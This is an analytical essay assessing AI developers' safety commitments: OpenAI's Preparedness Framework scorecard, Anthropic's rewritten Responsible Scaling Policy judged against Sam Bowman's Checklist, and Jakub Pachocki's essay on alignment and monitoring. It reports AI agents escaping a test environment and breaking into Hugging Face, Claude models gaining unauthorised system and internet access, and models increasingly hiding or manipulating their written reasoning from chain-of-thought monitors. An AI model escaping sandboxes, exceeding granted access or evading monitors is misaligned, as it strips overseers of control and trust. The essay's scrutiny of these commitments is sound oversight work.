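The last row shows how few consequences an employee can attach to a plan. Bowman could not fine Anthropic or stop a release by writing a plan. An author without authority over the company can promise only personal conduct, such as resigning, refusing a task or speaking publicly, and few people would want to commit to that in advance. A staff plan will therefore usually fail the test of consequences unless somebody else supplies them.

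A company's commitments can also be too vague to serve as public yardsticks. Anthropic has the power to act on its loose commitment in *Putting up Bumpers*, but the commitment includes no amount, date or consequence for breaking it.

A measure can pass the tests and still not be worthwhile. A company could publish the auditor's report on time and ignore everything in it. Vagueness is sometimes honest, because an author writing about AI systems that do not yet exist may not know which measurement will matter. The author can still give a date for deciding on the measurement, and outsiders can check whether the decision was made by then.

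### OpenAI's missing scorecard

OpenAI, for example, promised in its Preparedness Framework to keep a frequently updated scorecard of its models' risk in each category it tracked, both before and after safeguards. The promise was specific, OpenAI had the power to keep it, and anyone could check it online. But it had no firm deadline beyond "frequently updated", and no consequence for breaking it.

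When OpenAI released its model GPT-4o in May 2024, it wrote that the model did not score above "medium" in any category, but it did not give the score for each one. A critic who tracked the companies' promises complained about this repeatedly. OpenAI later added a short "Risk Scorecard" section to its page about the model. The section gave only an overall rating, which was "medium" both before and after safeguards. Because the overall rating was the highest rating in any category, readers learned that at least one category was at medium, but not which.

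The critic compared this with the wording of the framework and pointed out that OpenAI still hadn't published what it had described, and hadn't explained how it had tested the model. The critic was most frustrated that OpenAI was taking public credit for following its framework, and would probably have accepted an admission that it was behind schedule, with a new plan.

Five days later, OpenAI published a fuller report on GPT-4o, with test results and a scorecard broken down by category. The critic welcomed it but found it light on detail about some of the tests. The scorecard omitted the row for unidentified risks, but the critic had never thought that row made sense.

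The sequence fits the defenders' argument well up to the last premise. An outsider had a standard, found a gap and publicised it, and OpenAI closed the gap. However, OpenAI may have been preparing the report anyway, so the timing doesn't prove that the criticism worked. OpenAI also faced no visible penalty for the months in which the scorecard was missing. The critic also had an advantage that readers of a staff plan lack, because OpenAI could not dismiss the framework as somebody's personal opinion.

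Another of OpenAI's promises was much harder to use as a yardstick. In July 2023 the company announced that it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. When US senators asked in 2024 whether it still planned to honour this, OpenAI said it did, but described the commitment as one to AI safety across the whole company. The same critic objected that this was broader than the original purpose, and noted that many people had misunderstood the figure as 20% of all OpenAI's computing power, when it covered only what the company had secured by July 2023. The critic added that OpenAI could keep to the letter of the promise without using any of that computing power until 2027. The promise had a number and a period, but outsiders could not see the computing budget, and it was easy to argue about what counted. There was some answerability,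 since the senators got a reply, but it did not let them judge whether OpenAI was keeping its word.

### When companies lower their own yardsticks

Judging by the scorecard case, official promises seem much more useful than staff plans, but that advantage shrinks if a company can withdraw a promise when it becomes inconvenient. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels.

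One member of the review panel judged that Anthropic had replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors did, and that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Individual reviewers also pointed out that OpenAI's updated framework left room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in its earlier versions, and that Meta had backslid as well. The companies did this while publicly calling for a pause, though only if several companies in several countries stopped together.

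Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several prominent panel members share its concerns. This is a reason to treat the grades with caution, because they depend on the reviewers' judgement. It matters less for the finding about pauses, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy. A company may have good reasons for a change, since the world may be no safer if one careful developer stops and its less careful rivals carry on. But a pledge that depends on competitors is a worse yardstick, because outsiders must find out what the competitors are doing before they can tell whether the company has kept it.

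The change makes staff plans look better by comparison in one respect. A company can rewrite its own policy and then measure itself against the new text, but it can't do that with an employee's essay. If the essay recommended an unconditional pause at some danger level, that recommendation remains on record, with its date and reasons, after the company drops its official pledge. Old versions of the policy can also serve as a yardstick, as the Index shows, but they seldom give a named expert's reasons for believing the measure was necessary.

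The Index is meant to supply the parts of accountability that a written plan cannot. The institute asks questions, its panel passes judgement, and its stated aim is to put reputational pressure on companies to meet higher standards. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies, though he is not a neutral judge of that. The pressure can be mild. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic kept its overall grade of C+ and its first place, even though a reviewer blamed its retreat for damaging the whole industry's frameworks. The overall grade averages six areas of conduct, so high marks in some areas can hide a broken promise in another.

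The panel concluded that outsiders should hold companies to their word and press them to honour the promise to pause even if their competitors do not. It also argued that self-governance is no longer enough to make AI safety credible and that external verification is needed.

### Whether unenforced promises constrain anyone later

Research on other kinds of promise offers two accounts of how promises without penalties might still change conduct. The optimistic account is that a company is more likely to move towards an ideal it has not reached if it talks about it. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) made this argument about corporate social responsibility (CSR) in *CSR as Aspirational Talk*. They argued that a gap between a company's words and its actions is not necessarily bad and can stimulate improvement, because talk can influence actions as well as describe them. Once managers have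 announced an ideal, staff and outsiders can refer to it and demand that they act on it.

The 2013 article is a theoretical argument and does not test whether companies that talk more go on to do more. *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021), by the same three scholars, is more cautious. It says that researchers had neglected the path from talk to action, and that the outcome is uncertain because it depends on how other people take up the words. It borrows the philosopher John Austin's distinction between what a speaker does in saying something, such as making a promise, and the effect the words have on those who hear them. For example, a manager can make a genuine promise that nobody acts on.

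Other research is mixed. Emerald Publishing summarised Lisa Koep's interviews with CSR professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States, one of whom described public statements as a "commitment device". That is encouraging, but the interviewees' jobs involve such statements. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), another theoretical article, warns that a company's high-minded talk attracts its employees' attention at first, but that they disengage if managers keep repeating it while practice contradicts it.

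All of this concerns what managers say on a company's behalf, so it applies more directly to an executive's essay than to a researcher's personal blog. Employees who quoted a staff plan in meetings would be citing a colleague's advice, not their employer's promise.

Human rights treaties allow a statistical test, because governments ratify them voluntarily and their committees collect information but cannot punish violators. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, studied 153 countries from 1976 to 1999. Using reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International, they scored each government every year on a five-point scale, from rare to systematic use of murder, torture, forced disappearance and political imprisonment. They tested whether the scores were related to the number of core United Nations treaties the country had ratified, from none to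 six, and to the number of international nongovernmental organisations its citizens belonged to. Their model controlled for each government's past record and for national income, trade, democracy and population.

Governments that had ratified more treaties did not behave better, and in the main model they behaved somewhat worse. Guatemala, for example, had ratified all six treaties by 1992, and its violations reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. But countries with more links to international organisations had better records. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui called this the "paradox of empty promises". They argued that ratifying a treaty makes a repressive government look respectable and can relieve pressure on it, but the spread of treaties also strengthens human rights as a worldwide norm, which campaigners can then use against governments.

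The treaty half of the paradox is less secure than the half about international organisations. When the researchers allowed for differences between years, the harmful association with treaties was no longer statistically significant, while the beneficial one with international organisations remained. They could not tell whether ratification made governments worse or merely failed to stop a decline already under way, so the safer conclusion is that it brought no detectable improvement. The evidence about campaigners is also indirect, since the researchers counted memberships in international organisations of all kinds, not how often anyone confronted a government with a treaty. Countries with many memberships may also differ from others in ways the model did not account for.

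If the explanation is right, critics of staff plans can say that even formally signing a treaty did not by itself improve governments' behaviour and may have given them cover, and no company has signed an employee's plan. Defenders can point out that, according to Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, pressure from campaigners reached governments whether or not they had ratified. An AI company's refusal to adopt a plan would then matter less than whether organised groups kept confronting the company with it, year after year.

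## Anthropic's conduct measured against Sam Bowman's Checklist

In *The Checklist*, Bowman planned for what he called transformative AI, a system that could replace a person in any job people can do remotely, including AI research. He assumed that it is possible, that somebody will probably build it this decade, and that it could speed up AI research enough to produce substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years. He also assumed that powerful AI could be extraordinarily destructive if companies deployed it carelessly, and that aligning it takes real effort, which grows as the systems improve. He considered these assumptions plausible enough to plan for, though not certain.

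Bowman divided the Checklist into three stages, with 25 goals in total. Nineteen belong to "Preparation", before transformative AI (TAI) arrives. Six belong to "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", when AI of roughly human ability would do much of the remaining safety research. The final stage, "Life after TAI", has no goals. By then AI would be broadly superhuman, and a company could probably not recover from a major mistake. Bowman hoped that institutions with democratic legitimacy would be making the big decisions at that stage.

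By late 2026 Anthropic was near the end of the preparation stage, if not past it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude was writing a large majority of the code going into Anthropic's production systems by August. The company estimated that this had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It is therefore fair to assess Anthropic's progress on the preparation goals, although Bowman expected work on many of them to continue into the next stage.

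### Objections in 2024

The fullest criticism came from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, commenting on a forum copy of Sam Bowman's essay. He thought Bowman had asked for the strongest security too late. For early transformative AI, Bowman wanted to protect model weights from all but the most sophisticated state attacks. Greenblatt replied that a model able to make AI researchers more than five times as productive would be worth a state's best effort to steal, so its developer would need to withstand that effort from the start. He used a scale from RAND, an American research institute. Bowman's standard was around level SL4, which should stop routine state attacks, and Greenblatt wanted SL5, which should stop top-priority ones.

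Greenblatt also complained that the essay had no clear exit plan. Bowman wrote that before AI became substantially superhuman, developers would need to have "fully, perfectly solved" the core problems of alignment, or a related problem almost as hard, such as making AI reliably accept correction. After that, he wrote, governments would be making most of the decisions. Greenblatt saw no concrete research likely to produce a perfect solution, and feared that a government in charge would build wildly superhuman AI as fast as it could. He preferred to stop for several years at AI about as capable as top human experts, make it trustworthy enough to rely on, and use it to work out what to do next.

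Another reader gave the argument against stopping there. A company that had built such AI would probably have reckless rivals close behind, and might conclude that it had to reach superhuman AI first. Greenblatt answered that the US government and its allies should forbid anyone to go further. The reader doubted that they would be willing or able to enforce this. They disagreed largely about what governments would do, and Bowman had written little about that except that he expected them to be heavily involved.

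Bowman expected Anthropic's board to give an independent view of major safety decisions, supported by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps appoint directors. Greenblatt thought the company's leaders would in practice control the board, or persuade it to defer to experts who agreed with them, and that the Trust would defer to the board. He made an exception for directors with well-developed views of their own on AI safety. He also pointed out that Anthropic could amend its Responsible Scaling Policy with almost no consequences. He doubted that any developer could meet a reasonable safety standard at the critical stage, and thought it would matter a great deal whether Anthropic was clear about loosening its policy when it did so.

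Wei Dai, a longstanding writer on AI risk, applauded Bowman for publishing but found the content worrying. Bowman had defined alignment narrowly, as developers being able to steer their systems with confidence. Dai asked why anyone should expect the people doing the steering to be benevolent, or to stay so once they had great power. Dai also thought Bowman had ignored the race between companies and the risk of serious philosophical mistakes. Bowman wanted wise institutions to make the final decisions but had not explained where the wisdom would come from.

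Zvi Mowshowitz compared the plan to that of the Underpants Gnomes, cartoon characters whose business plan has only question marks between collecting underpants and making a profit. He thought the world would be vastly better off if Anthropic achieved everything on the list, but that many of the items amounted to doing the safety work properly and carefully. He could not find a method for doing that work.

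Bowman's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) partly supplied a method. It proposed catching misaligned models with many different tests and retraining them. Bowman was betting that a developer who kept doing this would reach a model with no warning signs after fairly few attempts, and that this model would very probably be aligned. The chief danger is that each retraining favours models that slip past the tests. Bowman wrote that with only two or three kinds of test, a few attempts could be enough to go wrong, but that a developer with a full set might plausibly make thousands before that happened. He expected the approach to start failing once AI was much better than people at reasoning about safety.

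The essay is about testing models, so it does not address Greenblatt's point about the board or Dai's about human failings. It is also less ambitious than the Checklist. Bowman conceded that the approach "largely gives up on" highly confident, principled arguments for safety, which in 2024 he had hoped research could provide.

### How Anthropic rewrote its policy on pausing

The Checklist assumed a company policy under which Anthropic would stop if it could not show that its models were safe. In the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, as PC Gamer later recalled. In Version 2.0, released in October 2024, six weeks after the Checklist, Anthropic retained its promise not to train or deploy models without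 adequate safeguards but loosened the rules for testing them. The 2023 version had included using 1% of computing power to draw out a model's full abilities and keeping a sixfold safety buffer. The September 2026 critic put similar measures near the top of a list of actions that would show a company was careful.

Anthropic made that change after failing to follow its own rules exactly. In a log of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) records that it finished one round of tests three days late, and that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged the effect on safety to be minimal, and extended the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic was candid about these lapses, but the log also shows that a company can respond to missing a standard by relaxing it.

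Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and was a complete rewrite. The company separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It turned its own plans into goals in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap and promised to grade itself on them. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The safeguards it thought necessary to keep catastrophic risk low became recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic would not commit to following them alone.

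*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) commits Anthropic to delaying its work, if necessary, in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay until it can do so or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It must then at least match their safeguards. Neither commitment applies if the race is close and even one leading company is careless. Anthropic also acknowledged that it would often lack the information to tell whether it was in either situation.

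The definition of "highly capable" is a further limit. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly helped to double the rate of AI progress. In July, Anthropic clarified that the second condition would not be met if AI sped up research dramatically but other factors kept overall progress steady. The company had sensible reasons for this, since it wanted to identify the point at which AI progress starts to speed itself up. But the commitments to delay depend on this threshold, so a narrower definition also postpones them.

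The most detailed defence of the rewrite came from Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He judged the old policy by whether it made staff do useful things they would otherwise have neglected. It had worked well for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Making a model resist them requires many departments with other priorities to cooperate, and a published standard helped persuade them. He concluded that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable.

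People generally understood the old policy's next set of requirements to include protecting Anthropic's most capable models from state-backed thieves, and the company's leaders thought those models might well arrive within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without slowing down drastically, possibly for years. Staff therefore had a reason to avoid concluding that a model had crossed the threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, reports this perverse incentive as one of the company's two main justifications for changing the policy. The other was that if a careful company stopped alone, it would fall behind and less careful ones would set the pace.

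Karnofsky also doubted that a pause by Anthropic would alarm anyone into acting. He expected it to make the company look deluded and encourage its rivals. The evidence of danger was often ambiguous. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models gave little help to people trying to make biological or chemical weapons. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky accepted that a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, but did not think he could define them well enough in advance to justify a commitment.

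Many readers objected that Anthropic had broken a promise. One recalled employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Karnofsky replied that he had never expected companies to pause voluntarily on a large scale, that the original proposal for such policies had allowed for escape clauses, and that a new kind of policy would inevitably change fundamentally. The reader did not object to Karnofsky's own statements but insisted that other employees had described the policy as unconditional. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz likewise wrote that Anthropic had abandoned commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

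Anthropic's own account supports the critics on this point. In its current policy, Anthropic writes that the earlier policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Karnofsky makes a serious argument that Anthropic should never have made this commitment, but his reasons do not show that the commitment wasn't made.

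Other readers worried that if no company has to show that its models are safe before it releases them, releasing them without proof will become normal practice across the industry. Another disputed Karnofsky's claim that no regulation came close to requiring ambitious safeguards, citing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to go ahead only if they judge the large-scale risks acceptable. One complained that hardly anyone had mentioned money. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a large personal interest in the company's growth. This is a reason to examine his argument closely, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

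Later revisions restored a little of what critics wanted. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

### Eight goals compared with the record

Bowman attached no consequence to missing any of his goals, so they all fail that test of a yardstick. Most do concern Anthropic, which has the power to act. The table gives each goal's weakest remaining point.

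| Goal | What Bowman wanted | Weakest point as a yardstick | What Anthropic had done by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying near the frontier | Access to leading technology, within strict safety limits | No measure of "close" | Built an internal model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 | Met |
| Safety cases | A report showing that a near-human-level system is safe, judged by stated criteria | Anthropic decides when the trigger has come | Published risk reports that have no pass mark | Partly met |
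| Security of model weights | ASL-3 protection, then defences against most state attacks, demonstrated to third parties | Outsiders can't inspect the defences | Activated ASL-3 and turned the higher standard into a recommendation | ASL-3 impossible to check; higher standard dropped |
| Interpretability | Evidence strong enough to be the core of a safety case | No date, and no definition of "strong" | Used it as one kind of evidence among several | Partly met |
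| Readiness to pause | Strategic and practical preparation to survive a long stop | Invisible until the company needs it | Ended the general duty to pause | Duty dropped; preparation impossible to check |
| Outside judges | Trusted organisations to whose decisions Anthropic would defer | Other people have to create them | Invited reviews that it need not follow | Partly met |
| Independent board | Sign-off on major decisions by people outside the work | Outsiders can't see the discussions | Left most decisions on Risk Reports to two executives | Partly met |
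| AI welfare | A small programme, easy improvements and trial policies | No measure of how much is enough | Started a programme and made some changes | Met |

Staying near the frontier is the easiest goal to assess. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had developed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz, reviewing that month's Risk Report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought this "Model 2" was probably the best in the world. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. But Bowman had made the goal subject to "potentially very demanding" safety constraints like those in the company's policy. Anthropic has since relaxed those constraints, so it stayed near the frontier under weaker ones than he described.

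Anthropic began writing something like a safety case before its policy required one. Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage human work, as a rehearsal for more capable models. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold at which its policy at the time required a full case, but admitted that it was becoming harder to be sure. It published a sabotage report anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. Doing more than its policy required counts against the view that the company only ever does the minimum.

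These reports do not set a standard that a model must meet. Bowman wanted Anthropic to set criteria that a safety case would have to satisfy before anyone approved it. Karnofsky explained that a Risk Report instead describes the current level of risk, whatever that level is. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to do next. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

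The METR reviews are also the best evidence on Bowman's goal of having outside organisations judge safety cases. He called the lack of widely trusted organisations to do this the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic could not fix directly. Greenblatt replied that the company could do more than Bowman suggested, for example by giving researchers better access to its models or encouraging job applicants to found such organisations instead. Anthropic has since given METR non-public material for several reviews, including METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and METR was free to disagree in public. But Bowman had suggested that Anthropic could commit to deferring to such organisations. Under the current policy, outside reviewers only comment, and Anthropic must arrange a full review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public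 version omits important information. The Trust can request one in other cases, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not requested one for the August report.

Security of model weights is the hardest goal to score because Anthropic changed its own requirements. In May 2025, the same month it activated the ASL-3 standard, it amended the policy so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that theft by the few employees capable of it would add little to the risks ASL-3 was meant to address. Karnofsky later wrote that staff had been confused about what the standard demanded. One interpretation was achievable but not very ambitious, and another was ambitious but not reasonably achievable. Anthropic described its main security controls in the February 2026 Risk Report, but readers can't test them. Bowman also wanted stronger protection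 for early transformative AI. The policy now lists RAND's SL4 among its recommendations to the industry, while Anthropic's own plan is to run ambitious research projects on security. It had launched these by April 2026, and they may eventually provide the protection Bowman wanted, but they don't yet.

Bowman hoped that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, would become a "near-uniquely valuable source of evidence about safety". Greenblatt gave it less than a 10% chance of cutting risk tenfold compared with simpler methods. By 2026 Anthropic was promising to make meaningful use of interpretability in its alignment assessments, alongside other tests. But in the August Risk Report it defined misalignment by what a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would object to, and added that such understanding might require interpretability tools that do not yet exist.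 By the company's own account, then, the tools cannot yet give the strong assurance Bowman had in mind.

Bowman wanted Anthropic to prepare for a possible pause. He warned that a long one could threaten the company's survival, and that planning could determine whether the damage to its finances and morale was fatal or recoverable. Anthropic may have made such plans in private. It has less reason to make them now that it is no longer obliged to stop when it is in a close race with careless rivals. Bowman had also warned against a policy so strict that it caused a clearly unwarranted pause, a concern Karnofsky shared. But unlike Karnofsky, Bowman still wanted the company to stop whenever it could not demonstrate adequate safeguards.

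Bowman described the board as "ultimately responsible for signing off on high-stakes decisions", such as releasing new frontier models. Under the current policy, the two executives make the final decision on a Risk Report and any plans that follow from it, then inform the board and the Trust. The executives need both bodies to approve the report only if a major reason for going ahead is that other companies' models make the extra risk from Anthropic's relatively small. This safeguard is useful because a company in a race will find that argument the most tempting. But the policy gives the board a narrower role than Bowman described, and readers cannot tell from it whether the directors think independently.

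AI welfare was the one goal on which some critics feared Anthropic would do too much. Bowman proposed a small early programme, in case AI systems turn out to have interests that matter morally. One commenter compared this to buying carbon offsets, and worried that the company would give up some of its ability to prevent catastrophes in order to have a clear conscience. Greenblatt suggested limiting welfare work to about 2.5% of resources. In April 2025 Anthropic announced a research programme on model welfare, and that August it gave two Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. In November it promised to preserve the weights of the models it had publicly released. These steps are in line with the modest effort Bowman proposed for this stage.

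The two goals that Anthropic clearly met interfered least with its business. Any AI company wants to stay near the frontier, and the welfare measures took few resources. The requirements it dropped, on security and pausing, were those most likely to slow it down. A company that cared only about growth would have produced much the same pattern, but so would a careful company that sincerely believed making sacrifices alone was useless, so Karnofsky's argument about competition matters greatly to any judgement of Anthropic's motives. The outside reviews fit the less cynical explanation better, since Anthropic gave METR the means to criticise it publicly and METR did so.

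### The LeCun Test

Bowman proposed a test for Anthropic's policy that he named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for dismissing fears of catastrophe from advanced AI. In the test, another developer adopts a copy of the policy as binding and puts someone in charge who thinks such fears are mostly nonsense. If the policy is well written, the developer should still behave safely, or at least fail "in a very visible and accountable way". Mowshowitz, who disliked much of the essay, loved this idea.

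A sceptic who considers the danger imaginary could follow version 3.4 without making their company much safer. The sceptic and a like-minded chief executive could write a Risk Report, conclude that the danger was small and approve it. The duty to delay would rarely apply, since the sceptic would seldom find that a model had crossed a threshold or that all rivals had strong safeguards. They could also set easy goals in the Roadmap. Karnofsky accepted that the policy doesn't force a company to write good reports or a good roadmap.

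The policy does better on visibility. At least 200 employees must receive the complete Risk Report, staff can report violations anonymously, and the company may not use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. If it removes material from the public version, it must disclose that it has done so. These rules should make it fairly hard for the company to hide a serious failure from everyone, though nobody outside the company could order a correction.

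The August 2026 report shows how much can come out under this system. According to a headline in The Next Web, Anthropic had run 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off. Mowshowitz originally doubted the value of such reports, but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming things it did not have to. But this is evidence about the people who now run Anthropic. The LeCun Test replaces them with a sceptic, who could publish far less under the same duties.

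Anthropic can still discover failures late. On 30 July it had separately reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing. Mowshowitz cited them against the August report's argument that the company's monitoring would catch badly misbehaving models. Claude had had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a review of old records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the access to a misconfiguration in another organisation's test environment and said the company was planning an independent review with METR. Anthropic takes the danger seriously, and a company that doubted it would probably overlook more.

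Bowman found it hard to see how the policy could pass unless the board committed to accepting the judgement of outside organisations or found some other way to make its decisions trustworthy to outsiders. He was writing about the 2023 version, which at least required a sceptic in charge to stop, break the rules or get the board to change them. Version 3.4 requires less of the person in charge, though it gives outsiders more to read.

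### What the Checklist added to the official policy

The Checklist was not needed to identify the most important change. Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online, so anyone could compare them with the new one and see that the company had given up its general duty to pause. Anthropic's list of changes also records the narrower security standard and the rewritten threshold for biological weapons. The Next Web explained that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people make new weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts.

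Some of Bowman's other goals only gave readers early notice of changes that Anthropic later made. In September 2024 he wrote that the company would move from fixed tests to broader arguments that a system was safe. Anthropic put a version of this into its policy in October, about six weeks later.

The essay added more where the policy was vague. It gave outsiders the LeCun Test, which is stricter than anything Anthropic has adopted. It also recorded that a senior researcher considered the policy untrustworthy without some outside authority or an equally convincing substitute, and that he expected the board to sign off on major releases. In 2026, a reader of the policy could see that METR's reviews were advisory, and one who had also read the Checklist could ask why Anthropic had settled for advice when one of its own research leaders had suggested deferring to outside judges.

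Publishing the Checklist also prompted predictions. In 2024 Greenblatt warned that Anthropic could easily amend its policy, and that it would probably have to choose between stopping and going ahead without meeting a reasonable standard of safety. The company amended the policy in that direction 17 months later. Greenblatt gave this warning in reply to Bowman's worry about unwarranted pauses, though he might have given it without the Checklist.

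The people who might have used the Checklist to judge Anthropic seem to have had little need for it. In February 2026, the readers who accused Anthropic of breaking its word relied on the old policy's wording and on what employees had told them in conversation.

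## When senior staff write and the company endorses

Sam Bowman could advise Anthropic but not direct it, whereas Jakub Pachocki runs research at OpenAI as its chief scientist. OpenAI published his personal warning about AI on its own site on 6 September 2026. His rank makes the warning better evidence, because he sees results that outsiders don't, and it gives him some power to act on the warning. But his rank also makes it harder to separate his opinions from OpenAI's policy.

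### The argument of "An Alien Mind"

Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's internal results led him to expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development. He worried that nobody was prepared for the consequences.

Pachocki thought the central difficulty was generalisation. A model has to keep acting on human values in situations unlike its training, including when it believes nobody is watching. He saw a weakness in each of the two main ways developers train for this. The first is to reward a model for following written principles, which works well on average but depends on how many situations the training covers. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pachocki noted that the agents had followed a rule against manipulating people but violated the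 spirit of other things they had been taught. The second is to build on the good behaviour a model picks up from its initial training text. But if developers then train the model hard enough on difficult goals, it may learn to distort its well-meaning reasoning to achieve them.

Pachocki considered checking the results of training arguably even more important than the training methods, because nobody has a satisfactory theory of when values will generalise. OpenAI's main bet has been to monitor the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Developers train the model on its results but not on its reasoning, so it has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reported that OpenAI could rely on this monitoring less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.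 Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing it out.

He thought the strongest argument for moving quickly was that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to defend it against dangerous AI, but he did not accept this as an excuse for recklessness. He concluded that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", where scaling means training models with ever more computing power. He wanted policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to develop into mandatory safety bars, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Until then, he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

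The words "for much longer" leave room to continue at full speed for a while. Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards self-improvement because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier, though he didn't think the field as a whole should greatly accelerate such research. Holden Karnofsky defended Anthropic's weaker policy on pausing with a similar argument about competition. If this reasoning is right, we should expect limited restraint from either company until some rule applies to both.

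### Whose promise it is

Pachocki gives most of his opinions as "I", but he speaks for the company in the sentence that matters most for judging OpenAI's conduct. He wrote that OpenAI will continue to seek technical solutions, build defences and "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

A chief scientist can say this with more authority than a researcher could, but he still answers to others, and OpenAI's official policy is the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that Sam Altman, the chief executive, reposted the essay and called it important. After that, OpenAI could hardly dismiss the essay as one employee's view, though Altman can recommend it without making every sentence company policy.

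OpenAI has since adopted Pachocki's diagnosis more clearly than his promise. Ten days after the essay, the new head of alignment research, Kai Chen, said "we" don't believe the industry has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at maximum speed. As quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Chen left out Pachocki's qualifier "for much longer", which makes the statement stronger. Taken literally, it means any company still going at maximum speed is already acting irresponsibly.

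The promise to withhold scaling passes only one of the five tests of a usable yardstick, the one about power, since OpenAI controls its own training. "Further scaling" could mean one training run or all of them, and OpenAI could withhold it for days or years. "As needed" doesn't specify a trigger. Pachocki didn't say who would decide what was needed, so in practice OpenAI decides. Outsiders can't see a training run that the company has chosen not to start, and he named no consequence for scaling anyway. If critics said that OpenAI should have stopped, it could reply that no pause was needed.

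Pachocki could have made a more exact promise. In August, OpenAI had put its largest planned training run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment". He could have written that this run would not start until an outside evaluator had published a report on whether OpenAI's monitors caught models that concealed their reasoning. Anyone could then have checked whether the report came first.

### The June plan

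Three months before the essay, Altman and Pachocki (2026) signed *Built for broad benefit*, which was more clearly a company plan. They wrote as "we" and set OpenAI three goals: to build an automated AI researcher, accelerate the economy, and give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. They believed that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff, and argued that people would need this help to make enough progress on alignment.

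They also wanted an international organisation that could coordinate the leading developers and slow them down when necessary, but they didn't say that OpenAI would slow down alone. Pachocki's essay therefore went further on restraint than the company's plan, but it was a more personal document. The plan gave a date for automating research, but neither document gave one for slowing down.

OpenAI was moving quickly towards the goal that had a date. On the day it published the essay, it also reported that AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work in its research organisation. According to Constantin, by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model time a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers.

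### Two pauses and a release

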